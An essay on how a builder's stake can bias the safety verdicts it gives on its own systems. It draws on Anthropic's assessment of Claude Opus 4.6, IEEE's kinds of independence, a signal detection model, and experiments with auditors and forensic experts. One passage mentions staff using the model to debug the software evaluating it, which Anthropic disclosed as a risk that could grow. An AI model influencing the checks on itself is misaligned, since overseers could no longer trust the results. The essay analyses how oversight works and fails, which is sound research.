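# When the people who build a system also judge its safety

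## Who tests a system, and what they stand to gain or lose

Safety testing means finding out, before people depend on a product, whether it could do harm and how much. In many industries, including artificial intelligence (AI), the organisation that makes a product also does much of the testing. In February 2026, for instance, the AI company Anthropic had to judge whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of a junior researcher. Most of the company's automated tests of that ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own technical staff in that month's Risk Report. The company reported that none of them thought the model could do the job, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

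Those 16 people worked for the firm whose model they were judging, and they knew the work and the model better than almost anyone outside it. People in engineering, medicine and finance have long asked which of these facts matters more for the quality of such a verdict. To ask this properly, one has to know who does what and what each of them stands to gain or lose.

### Roles

The builder is whoever designs, trains, funds or sells the system, whether one engineer or a whole company. A tester runs the system through set tasks and records how it does. A red-teamer deliberately tries to make it fail or do harm, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A safety monitor, such as the person behind the wheel of an automated test car, watches the system while it runs and raises an alarm or steps in when something looks wrong. An overseer is anyone whose job is to find or report danger,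 whatever they stand to gain from the system. Overseers include testers, red-teamers, monitors, reviewers and inspectors.

One person can hold several of these jobs. An engineer who helped train a model may spend the weeks before its release attacking it, then take shifts monitoring its logs. The people in Anthropic's survey were builders who acted as testers only while they answered the questionnaire.

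Companies divide the work of judging safety to some extent. Anthropic describes how it does this in the system card for Opus 4.6, the technical document released with the model. Three internal teams tested for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, a fourth team called Alignment Stress Testing criticised it, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. Outside experts contributed some tests and advice. These overseers had different roles, but nearly all of them were Anthropic employees.

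### Kinds of stake

A stake is anything a judge gains or loses by the system's success. The most obvious stake is money, including pay, bonuses, and equity, which can be worth a great deal if the next model sells. Career is almost as obvious a stake, since a tester may want promotion from a manager who wants the launch, and holding up three releases in a row is likely to make the tester unpopular. Effort already spent is a stake too, because finding the system dangerous can mean that two years of work were wasted. Judges may also feel loyal to their colleagues, or believe that the project will cure diseases or that the world is safer if their company develops the technology first.

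People can have a stake in a system through effort, loyalty or belief without any money being involved. An unpaid volunteer can have all three, and so can an academic who has championed a technology for a decade. Career interests are partly financial, but people also care about their standing when it brings no pay rise. Conflict-of-interest rules handle money much better than these other stakes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) endorses a rule that nobody should evaluate an AI company in which they or their close family hold shares. It offers no such rule for political and ideological conflicts, and calls for more research on how to gauge them. People can list their shares on a disclosure form, but it is hard to see how they would record their beliefs on one.

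Outside evaluators also have something to gain or lose. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluation firm that depends on AI companies for business has a reason to keep them happy. The need for access can create similar pressure. Developers decide who gets to examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing that access, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). A researcher who has built a reputation on predicting disaster, by contrast, gains something if the system proves dangerous, which probably biases them towards finding danger.

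### Six points where judgement enters

A system's test score depends on choices people make at every stage, from planning the test to reaching a verdict, and what those people stand to gain or lose can influence any of these choices.

Somebody has to choose what to test. A worry such as "this model could help a novice make a pathogen" is too vague to measure, so the designers work out how the harm would come about, turn that into questions a test can answer, and decide what counts as a pass. The tests won't detect a danger that nobody thought of. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, largely control these choices at present, along with who does the testing and who pays for it.

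Test results depend a good deal on how hard the testers try. In one of Anthropic's automated evaluations, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work) as with the standard one. A team that tried only the standard scaffold would have reported a much weaker model in good faith. Time pressure also affects testing. It led Anthropic's staff to use Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company did not consider this a significant risk with that model, but disclosed it as a risk that could grow.

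Scoring is easy when a computer can mark the answer, but often it can't. In a trial of how much Opus 4.6 helped people with a biology task, the laboratory protocols they produced contained "critical errors" that would have made the protocols fail, and someone had to decide which errors counted as critical.

The Opus 4.6 case depended on how Anthropic interpreted a test score. The designer of one of the company's internal suites of research tasks had set a threshold of 0.6 by judgement. A score below it would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. That could mean that the model had reached that level, or that the test had stopped being informative. Anthropic chose the second interpretation and relied on its staff's impressions instead. That interpretation may well be right, but the people who made it had a large stake in the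 outcome.

Then someone writes the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers can rarely tell from published information whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. Finally, someone decides whether to release the system, delay it or add safeguards. That requires judging how much danger is acceptable, which no test can settle. At Anthropic the chief executive shares that decision, so any separation of roles at lower levels does not extend to it.

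Bias at an early step is hard to correct later, because even a careful scorer can only score the tests that somebody chose to run.

### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers were working on this problem decades before frontier models existed. IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, publishes Standard 1012 on verification and validation, which means checking that a system matches its specification and does what its users need. The current edition came out in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The definitions below come from an annex to the 2004 edition, which divides independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005).

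Technical independence means the checkers took no part in developing the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools, or test any tools they share with the developers, in case a fault in the tool hides a fault in the product. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation, which chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings to the programme's management without asking the developers first. Financial independence means somebody outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so that nobody can obstruct an unwelcome inquiry by withholding funds.

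An overseer can have one kind of independence and lack another. According to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center in the early 1990s reported to the centre's director and not to the Space Shuttle programme. This made it managerially independent, since the programme could not give it orders. But the programme's own office provided part of the money for the safety office's checking, and so had some control over its funding.

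An AI evaluator can have technical independence without managerial independence. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, applied its own criteria and drew partly on its own evidence, which gave it a fair degree of technical independence. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication, so METR did not have managerial independence in IEEE's sense, even though Anthropic let the review appear without redactions. The terms were looser for at least one later report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which the participating companies had no right to approve.

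IEEE also graded five common arrangements by how much of each kind of independence they preserve.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the main contractor, which also does some or all of the building | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
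| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who wrote the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, checking mainly that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The classical form is usually required where a software error could kill people. The label "embedded" can be confusing, because in AI an "embedded evaluator" is an outsider who works inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

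Only managerial and financial independence directly affect what testers stand to gain or lose. Technical independence addresses a different problem: people who share the developers' assumptions can overlook the same errors, even if they care little about the result. So when an outside team finds a fault that the builders missed, it may be because the team had no stake in the result, or simply because someone else looked. Distance can also delay feedback. According to US Air Force representatives who spoke to the National Academies' committee, the further a checking team is from the developers, the longer its findings take to reach them.

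### First, second and third parties

People in AI more often use a coarser scheme. First-party evaluation is testing by the builder, second-party evaluation is testing by a contractor the builder hires, and third-party evaluation is testing by a body that does not answer to the builder. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, call independent, third-party evaluation a cornerstone of AI accountability. Not every case fits neatly into one category. METR's review, with its veto clause, is not clearly second-party or third-party.

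The term "third-party" is often used broadly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, applies it even to outside assessors whom a developer brings in because its own testers lack the staff or expertise. Under the definitions above, that is second-party work. The distinction matters because a developer that is unhappy with an assessor it hired can hire another. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could take its business to another. The agencies therefore had a financial stake in the ratings they gave, even though they were separate companies with their own staff.

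### Two views of the builder as judge

On one view, having a stake in a system makes people understate its dangers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) says that AI companies "cannot credibly evaluate their own products", for the same reasons that a company cannot audit its own accounts or a drug firm approve its own drugs. People can understate danger without lying. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also describe groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. Someone who hopes for a pass may also check worrying results more often than comforting ones.

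The word "credibly" matters in that quotation because a company's verdict on its own product might be accurate and still give a stranger no reason to believe it. Much of the case for outside evaluation is about this kind of trust, and it would stand even if insiders were excellent judges. Whether they are in fact worse judges is a separate, empirical question.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessment can complement their work but not replace it. Critics of self-assessment accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often lack the access they need to assess risk, and Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that companies hold much of the necessary expertise and data. A person who trained a model may recognise at once that a strange score comes from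 a broken test. IEEE also saw a place for internal checking when the staff's familiarity with the software is worth more than objectivity.

Defenders of the builder can add that a company whose product does harm loses customers, faces lawsuits and may not survive, so its staff have good reason to look hard for faults. This argument is weaker than the one about knowledge, because the builder bears only a share of the harm that falls on strangers, and the manager who wants approval this month may have moved on by the time anything goes wrong. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on the economics of safety regulation, make the related point that those who run a risky activity know most about its risks but may still spend too little on understanding or reducing them.

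A builder may see more of a system's danger than an outsider does but report less of it, which makes everyday evidence hard to interpret. According to NASA's software handbook, problems on projects as large as the Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on them. The engineers' deep knowledge was evidently not enough to find these problems earlier. But the engineers also had a stake in the projects, and the handbook attributes the later discoveries to new tools and new perspectives, so the episode doesn't show whether that stake played a part. Such accounts also don't usually count what outside checkers missed. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because outsiders who rate a system as more dangerous than its builders do may be less biased or may just know less.

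Telling the views apart requires varying people's stake while holding their knowledge fixed, and varying their knowledge while holding their stake fixed. The cleanest design would give a group of people identical evidence and give some of them, chosen at random, a reason to want the system to pass. If stakes distort judgement, those people should produce more misses (dangerous systems called safe). If knowledge matters more, the stake should make little difference, and outsiders given the builders' information should agree with the builders more, even though the builders keep their stake. Ignorance should also produce both misses and false alarms (safe systems called dangerous), whereas a stake in success should produce mainly misses.

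All of this depends on finding out afterwards which systems were dangerous. We can seldom find this out for a frontier model that has not yet caused a disaster. It is easier in medicine, where researchers can see whether each patient in a trial survives.

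## A model of how knowledge and a stake affect judgement

Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways a stake could make a verdict too favourable, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. They have also described effects that make insiders better or stricter judges. A simple model from the study of perception shows how the two kinds of effect trade off.

### How a stake could tilt a verdict

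In the simplest mechanism, deliberate shading, the judge sees the danger but reports less of it to keep a client or a launch date. According to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, economists who model auditing (an outside firm's check of a company's accounts) usually assume this. In their models, an auditor chooses between an honest audit and collusion with the managers. If shading is the main problem, judges' private opinions should stay accurate, and heavier penalties for false reports should work. Investigators should also sometimes find an email in which a judge admits the truth.

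Motivated reasoning affects judges while they are still forming an opinion. *The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) separates the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People with the second wish choose the beliefs and strategies that seem most likely to lead to that conclusion, but they still have to construct a justification that looks reasonable. The bias should therefore be largest where the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's score of 0.613 against a threshold of 0.6 left plenty of room for interpretation, whereas a model that had already done serious harm would leave very little. Judges' private opinions should lean the same way as their public ones, as they did in the experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), even when participants were paid for accuracy. Penalties for lying should have little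 effect, because the judges believe what they are saying.

Memory can produce a similar bias with no money involved. Someone who has argued for a system for months can easily recall the points in its favour, and Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest that these points then dominate when the same person tries to judge it impartially. If they are right, the bias would remain after the stake is gone. An engineer who moved from the product team to the safety team would still be more biased than a colleague who never had to argue for the product.

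People also defend their own past decisions, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1974) is an early paper on how personal responsibility for a choice affects commitment to it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly over the line, and the auditor looks away because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, and by the fourth the auditor and client are hiding it together. If this account is right, the bias should grow with each approval, and a new auditor on the same pay should be stricter. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation and found conditional support for giving later decisions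 to someone who did not make the first one.

Selection can make a whole workforce too optimistic even if every member reasons honestly. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that rational people who start with different opinions tend to choose actions whose chances of success they overestimate. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of doing serious harm, honest guesses are spread evenly between 2% and 18%, and only people who guess below 10% will work on it. The staff will then put the risk at 6% on average. If staff who later become worried resign, the average falls further. Recruits would be too optimistic from their first day, and taking away their shares would not correct this.

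### What pulls the other way

The most direct attempt to weigh expertise against bias is a model of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), set out in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013). Committees of scientists judge NIH grant applications, and some reviewers work in the same narrow area as the applicant. In the model, the committee gains the project's true quality, Q, if it funds the project, and a fixed amount, U, if it uses the money elsewhere. A reviewer from the applicant's area can judge Q more accurately than an outsider, but also receives a private bonus, B, whenever a project in that area is funded. This reviewer therefore recommends any project with an expected quality above U − B, whereas an unbiased reviewer would recommend only those above U. The committee can't tell which recommended projects fall between the two thresholds.

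If B is small, the committee still does best to follow the reviewer's advice. Above a certain size of B, the committee ignores the advice, however much the reviewer knows. By the same logic, a builder's verdict on its own system would be of no use to anyone else if the builder's stake were large enough, even if the builder were well informed.

Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the published version of the work, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise at least matched the harm from their bias. Excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects, as measured by later citations, by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Closeness doesn't always make reviewers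 lenient, either. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes a study in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

I would not carry the 3% over to safety testing, where a missed danger can cost far more than a weak grant.

 

Access works much like expertise. Someone who can read the training logs, run the model without its safeguards and question the engineer who wrote a test has more evidence about each system than someone who sees only the finished product.

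Liability and reputation affect how willing a judge is to raise an alarm. In the model of *Optimal Expectations*, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so their beliefs are biased towards optimism, most strongly when mistakes do them little harm. Penalising a judge's mistakes more heavily should therefore reduce the bias. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues doubt that the fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation is enough. An auditor who reports a problem loses income and goodwill at once, while the penalty for staying silent is uncertain and may be years away. People choosing between a sure loss now and a possible larger one later tend to risk the larger one.

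### Signal detection theory

Knowledge changes how well a judge can tell dangerous systems from safe ones, and a stake changes how much evidence the judge wants before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory measures that ability and that threshold separately.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the idea with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. Some healthy eyes have high pressure and some diseased ones have low pressure, so a doctor who relies on pressure will make some errors whatever cut-off they choose. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also sends more healthy people for treatment.

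For safety testing, suppose a judge sums up all the evidence about a system in one number, where higher means more worrying. Safe systems produce numbers that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Dangerous systems follow the same curve moved up by d, written N(d,1). The distance d is the judge's sensitivity. The judge raises an alarm when the number exceeds a threshold, c. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

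- share of dangerous systems missed = Φ(c − d)
- share of safe systems that set off a false alarm = 1 − Φ(c)

A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two curves, at d/2, and makes both kinds of error equally common. Researchers usually model a reward for one answer as a shift in the threshold, as *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* does for monkeys that earn more for one choice than for the other. A stake in the system's success likewise raises the threshold, c, and the tilt is how far c moves above d/2.

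### An insider and an outsider

In this example, an insider has d = 2 and an outsider, who knows less, has d = 1. The numbers are invented, but they show how the two effects combine. The last column assumes that half of all systems are dangerous.

| Judge | d | c | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, no tilt | 2 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Insider, tilt of 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
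| Insider, tilt of 0.8 | 2 | 1.8 | 42.1% | 3.6% | 22.8% |
| Outsider, no tilt | 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

Without a stake, the insider is better than the outsider in every respect. A tilt of 0.5 is enough to make the insider miss as many dangers as the outsider. With a tilt of 0.8, the insider would pass 42 of 100 dangerous systems and stop 4 of 100 safe ones, while the outsider would pass 31 of the dangerous systems and stop 31 of the safe ones.

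The insider makes fewer errors than the outsider (46 against 62) but misses more dangers (42 against 31), so the choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With equal numbers of safe and dangerous systems, the outsider is the better sole judge once a miss does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one system in ten is dangerous, a miss has to do about 22 times as much harm.

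Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory*, note that a lenient judge and a jumpy one can have the same overall accuracy. With d = 2, thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 both give about 81% correct answers, but the jumpy judge, at 0.5, misses 6.7% of dangers, while the lenient one, at 1.5, misses 30.9%.

An unbiased judge may set a high threshold. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common danger is and how much harm each kind of error does. For the bell curves used here, it is c = d/2 + ln(S)/d. S is the ratio of safe to dangerous systems, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss, where harm means how much worse the error is than the right answer. The insider's threshold of 1.8 would be right if S were about 5, for example if safe systems were five times as common as dangerous ones and both errors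 were equally harmful. If one system in ten were dangerous but a miss did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, S would be 0.45 and the insider's best threshold would be about 0.6. A stake makes judges use the harm to themselves in this formula instead of the harm to the public.

The same formula covers selection, because people who sincerely think danger is rare will set a high threshold even if they care about the public as much as anyone does. The formula also divides by d, so a given change in S moves a poorly informed judge's threshold further than a well-informed one's. Lynn and Barrett make the general point that the best threshold depends on sensitivity. Knowledge may therefore partly protect judgement from the effect of a stake, though insiders usually have both more knowledge and a larger stake.

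### Adding a second judge

Suppose the insider with the tilt of 0.8 and the neutral outsider both examine every system, and either can raise the alarm. A danger then gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens for 42.1% × 30.9% = 13.0% of dangerous systems. False alarms rise to 33.3%, because a safe system passes only if both pass it. Total errors, at 23.2%, are slightly higher than for the tilted insider alone, but far fewer of them are missed dangers.

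This gain depends on the two judges making different mistakes. If the outsider sees only material that the insider selected, both will miss a danger that doesn't show up in it. Swets and colleagues warn of a related error in statistical prediction, where counting the same information twice doubles its proper weight. Similarly, two verdicts of "safe" based on the same test log are weaker evidence of safety than two based on separate tests. In the extreme case where the insider also misses every dangerous system that the outsider misses, the pair lets through 30.9% of dangerous systems, the same as the outsider alone.

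Sharing information can also make the outsider a better judge. Suppose the outsider has exactly the insider's evidence and skill, so that both see the same number, but keeps a neutral threshold of 1. The pair then misses 15.9% of dangers and has a false alarm rate of only 15.9%. The outsider catches none of the insider's honest mistakes, but removes the whole effect of the stake.

Shared funding does more damage. If the outsider depends on the builder for income and also raises the threshold by 0.8, to 1.3, the outsider alone misses 61.8% of dangers. The pair then misses 26.0%, twice as many as with a neutral outsider, even though their evidence is still independent. Adding a second judge makes things worse if the builder stops a release only when both judges object. Even with a neutral outsider, that rule would let through 59.9% of dangerous systems.

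### What the model leaves out

The threshold c can't show why a judge is lenient, because deliberate shading and sincere self-deception both raise it. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) note in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* that signal detection theory cannot separate a changed perception from a changed way of responding. Distinguishing shading from self-deception takes other evidence, such as private estimates.

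The model also takes the evidence as given, but people with a stake often help to produce it. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, found that people stopped collecting evidence sooner when it pointed to the answer they wanted. Stopping early in this way lowers d as well as raising c. If a judge averages independent tests of equal quality, sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of tests, so an insider who stops after a quarter of the planned tests has half the sensitivity. An insider who would have had d = 2 then has d = 1, which is no better than the outsider's.

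More importantly, the model leaves out the choice of what to test. If nobody tests for a certain danger, systems that have it look just like safe ones, so d is 0 for that danger however expert the judge is. Even the insider with the neutral threshold of 1 would miss 84.1% of such systems and catch the rest only by luck.

A builder also chooses which results to publish. Suppose one runs five independent tests on a dangerous system, each with d = 2, and publishes only the most reassuring result. A reader with no stake and a threshold of 1 would wrongly pass the system 57.8% of the time. If the builder published the average of all five results instead, the same reader would pass it 1.3% of the time.

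## Experiments that assign or remove a stake

The tilts in the worked example were made up, but experiments that assign people a stake at random can measure real ones. Participants don't choose their side, and neither side knows more than the other, so a consistent gap between the two sides' verdicts is probably due to the stake.

### Auditors and their clients

The 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues tested whether private opinions lean the same way as public ones. The researchers began with 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, who had five years' experience on average. Nine later asked the researchers to leave their answers out.

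Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a chain of sports shops sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income for the current year, although it would owe some members discounts for decades. The auditors had to say whether they accepted the company's accounting and what the right figure would be. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the rest that they were working for an outside investor, such as a mutual fund thinking of buying shares, who would presumably want to know the true state of its finances.

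Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = .037). Each auditor judged five cases, so the gap amounts to two extra approvals for every five auditors.

The auditors' own figures also favoured the company more when they worked for it, but the paper reports this difference as not significant, and its statistics are inconsistent. The printed F value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, is 4.07. With this many participants, that corresponds to a p value of about .046, just below the usual cut-off of .05, but the printed p value is .081. At least one of the two printed numbers is wrong, so I would give this result little weight.

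Eight percentage points is a small effect, but the stake was very weak. It consisted of a few words at the top of each case, with no real client or fee. The participants also had reasons to watch for bias, since they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The comparison group was not neutral, however, because an auditor who works for an investor may be stricter than usual. The cases also had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth.

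Longer experience made no difference to the verdicts. Auditors who worked out their own figure before seeing the company's were about as likely to approve the company's figure as those who did so afterwards. This suggests that forming their own view first may not protect reviewers from bias, although an experiment with 130 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

### Paying people to be impartial

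The auditors' experiment didn't reward honest opinions, so the auditors could have been adjusting their answers to suit the client. Moore and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that rewarded honesty. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company called E-Settle. Each group had a buyer and a seller, each advised by their own agent, and all four read the same background report.

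After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They were asked to be as impartial as they could, and they earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors' value was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

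The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, when those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. People who underestimate their own bias this badly can't correct for it, even if they want to.

The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some relied on their client to reward them afterwards with "future business" worth up to $10. The pay scheme had no significant effect on the private estimates, and even agents on the flat fee leaned towards their client's side. A bias can evidently arise without money at stake. But the 56 agents were spread over two sides and three pay schemes, which left only about nine in each group, too few to rule out an effect of money.

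Pay did affect the advice that agents gave openly. Agents hoping for future business endorsed their client's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for other agents. In two-thirds of their suggested revisions, they advised the client to take a more extreme position, so their frequent revisions aren't evidence of independence. A developer's hired reviewer could likewise send back pages of comments without challenging the main conclusion.

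In another experiment, with 112 people, every agent received the flat fee and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. Estimates from agents who never met their clients favoured those clients by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .11).

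Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The agents could bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' value, and 57% did, but only 25% of all the agents' estimates were that close.

The private estimates may not have been entirely sincere. The agents gave them after advising their clients, and some may have repeated a figure to avoid contradicting themselves. Moore and colleagues accept this, but point out that working professionals probably feel the same pressure more strongly. An engineer who has defended a model at a launch meeting would find it awkward to give a different opinion the next day.

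One explanation is that people read the evidence from their own side's point of view and can't undo this afterwards. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment for this idea, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995). People were assigned sides in a legal dispute, and those who learned their side only after reading the case file were less biased than those who knew it from the start. This suggests that independence matters most before a reviewer first sees the evidence, and that moving someone off the product team just before the final review may be too late.

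### Experts who believe that one side hired them

Members of the public role-playing company sales may be easier to sway than specialists doing their usual work. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The files came from four real cases of sexual offending, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The experts scored each offender with two standard risk-assessment tools.

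Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, according to the study's abstract as quoted in a law blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013). If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a prosecution expert would give the offender a higher score than a defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%.

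The gap was larger on the PCL-R than on the more structured Static-99R. The PCL-R is a checklist for psychopathy on which the expert has to decide, for instance, whether someone is "glib". On the Static-99R, the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013), a blog post and so a weaker source. This pattern fits motivated reasoning. It also suggests that fixing the scoring rules in advance and making them as specific as possible could reduce the gap even if the experts keep their stake.

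The experiment compared two sides that both had a stake, so it can't show how far either was from a neutral expert. A builder's reviewers might differ from a neutral judge by only part of the gap between the two sides. But unlike the auditors, these experts thought they were advising on real people, which makes the result more relevant to professional safety testing.

### Responsibility for an earlier decision

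There is weaker evidence that having to defend their own past decisions biases people. It goes back to an experiment Staw published in 1976. Participants imagined they were the chief financial officer of a struggling company and chose which of two product divisions should get $10 million for development. They then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. Other participants read that someone else had made the first choice. People put much more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

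Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had. They found no sign of the effect. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, and it made no difference who had made the first choice (p = .83). People who had chosen a failing division themselves did not favour it more than others did (p = .70).

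Staw asked the people who made the first choice to write down their reasons. Białek and colleagues left this step out because it might also make the chosen division easier to remember. This difference could matter if people have to argue for a decision before they feel bound by it. In that case, Staw's version is closer to the position of a safety team that has already signed a report approving last year's model.

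Other attempts have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one earlier study that found the effect in simulated management decisions, one that failed to find it in marketing, and one that found it among German but not Chinese participants. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and found that people did react differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they were responsible for the original investment. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reported "partial support" for Staw. (Researchers preregister a study by recording their plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later.)

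The story of the auditor who slides from a borderline approval into fraud over four years is plausible, but the laboratory evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of working for one side. The case for giving a new reviewer the second decision is therefore modest.

### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is easier than separating the roles, since a reviewer only has to reveal who is paying. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016) point out in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* that corporate governance reforms and rules on auditor independence are based on the assumption that disclosure reduces bias.

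An experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), described in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for another participant, who earned money for guessing the value accurately. Some advisers earned more the higher that guess was, and they gave inflated estimates. When the experimenters told the guessers about this conflict, the advisers inflated their estimates much further. The guessers allowed for some exaggeration but not enough, and ended up worse off than if they had not been told.

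Cain and colleagues suggested that disclosure gives advisers a kind of moral licence, so they feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the client. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect the client to discount what they say.

Those advisers had no reputation to protect, so Deck and Tracy ran an experiment with advisers who did. Their 72 volunteers played repeated rounds as clients or advisers. Clients chose an adviser, picked one of two jars based on that adviser's estimates, and then gave the adviser a rating of one to five stars that later clients could see. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who chose them, plus a 50-cent bonus if the client picked jar A. The advisers' estimates favoured jar A when clients knew about the bonus, but showed no systematic bias when clients didn't.

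This supports the argument that fear for their reputation can keep judges honest, but the experiment's conditions favored honesty. Clients learned the exact value of the jar they had picked and the rough value of the other one within the same round, so advisers who gave bad advice soon lost stars. The users of an AI risk report may not learn for years, if ever, whether it was right. The sample was also small, with 18 advisers in each version of the experiment.

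The coin-jar experiments give little reason to think that a funding statement at the front of a safety report makes the report less lenient. I wouldn't conclude from them that reviewers should hide their funding, because readers need to know about a conflict to find a different reviewer. Professional auditors also have licences and codes of conduct, which might change how they respond to disclosing a conflict.

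### Changing who pays the auditor

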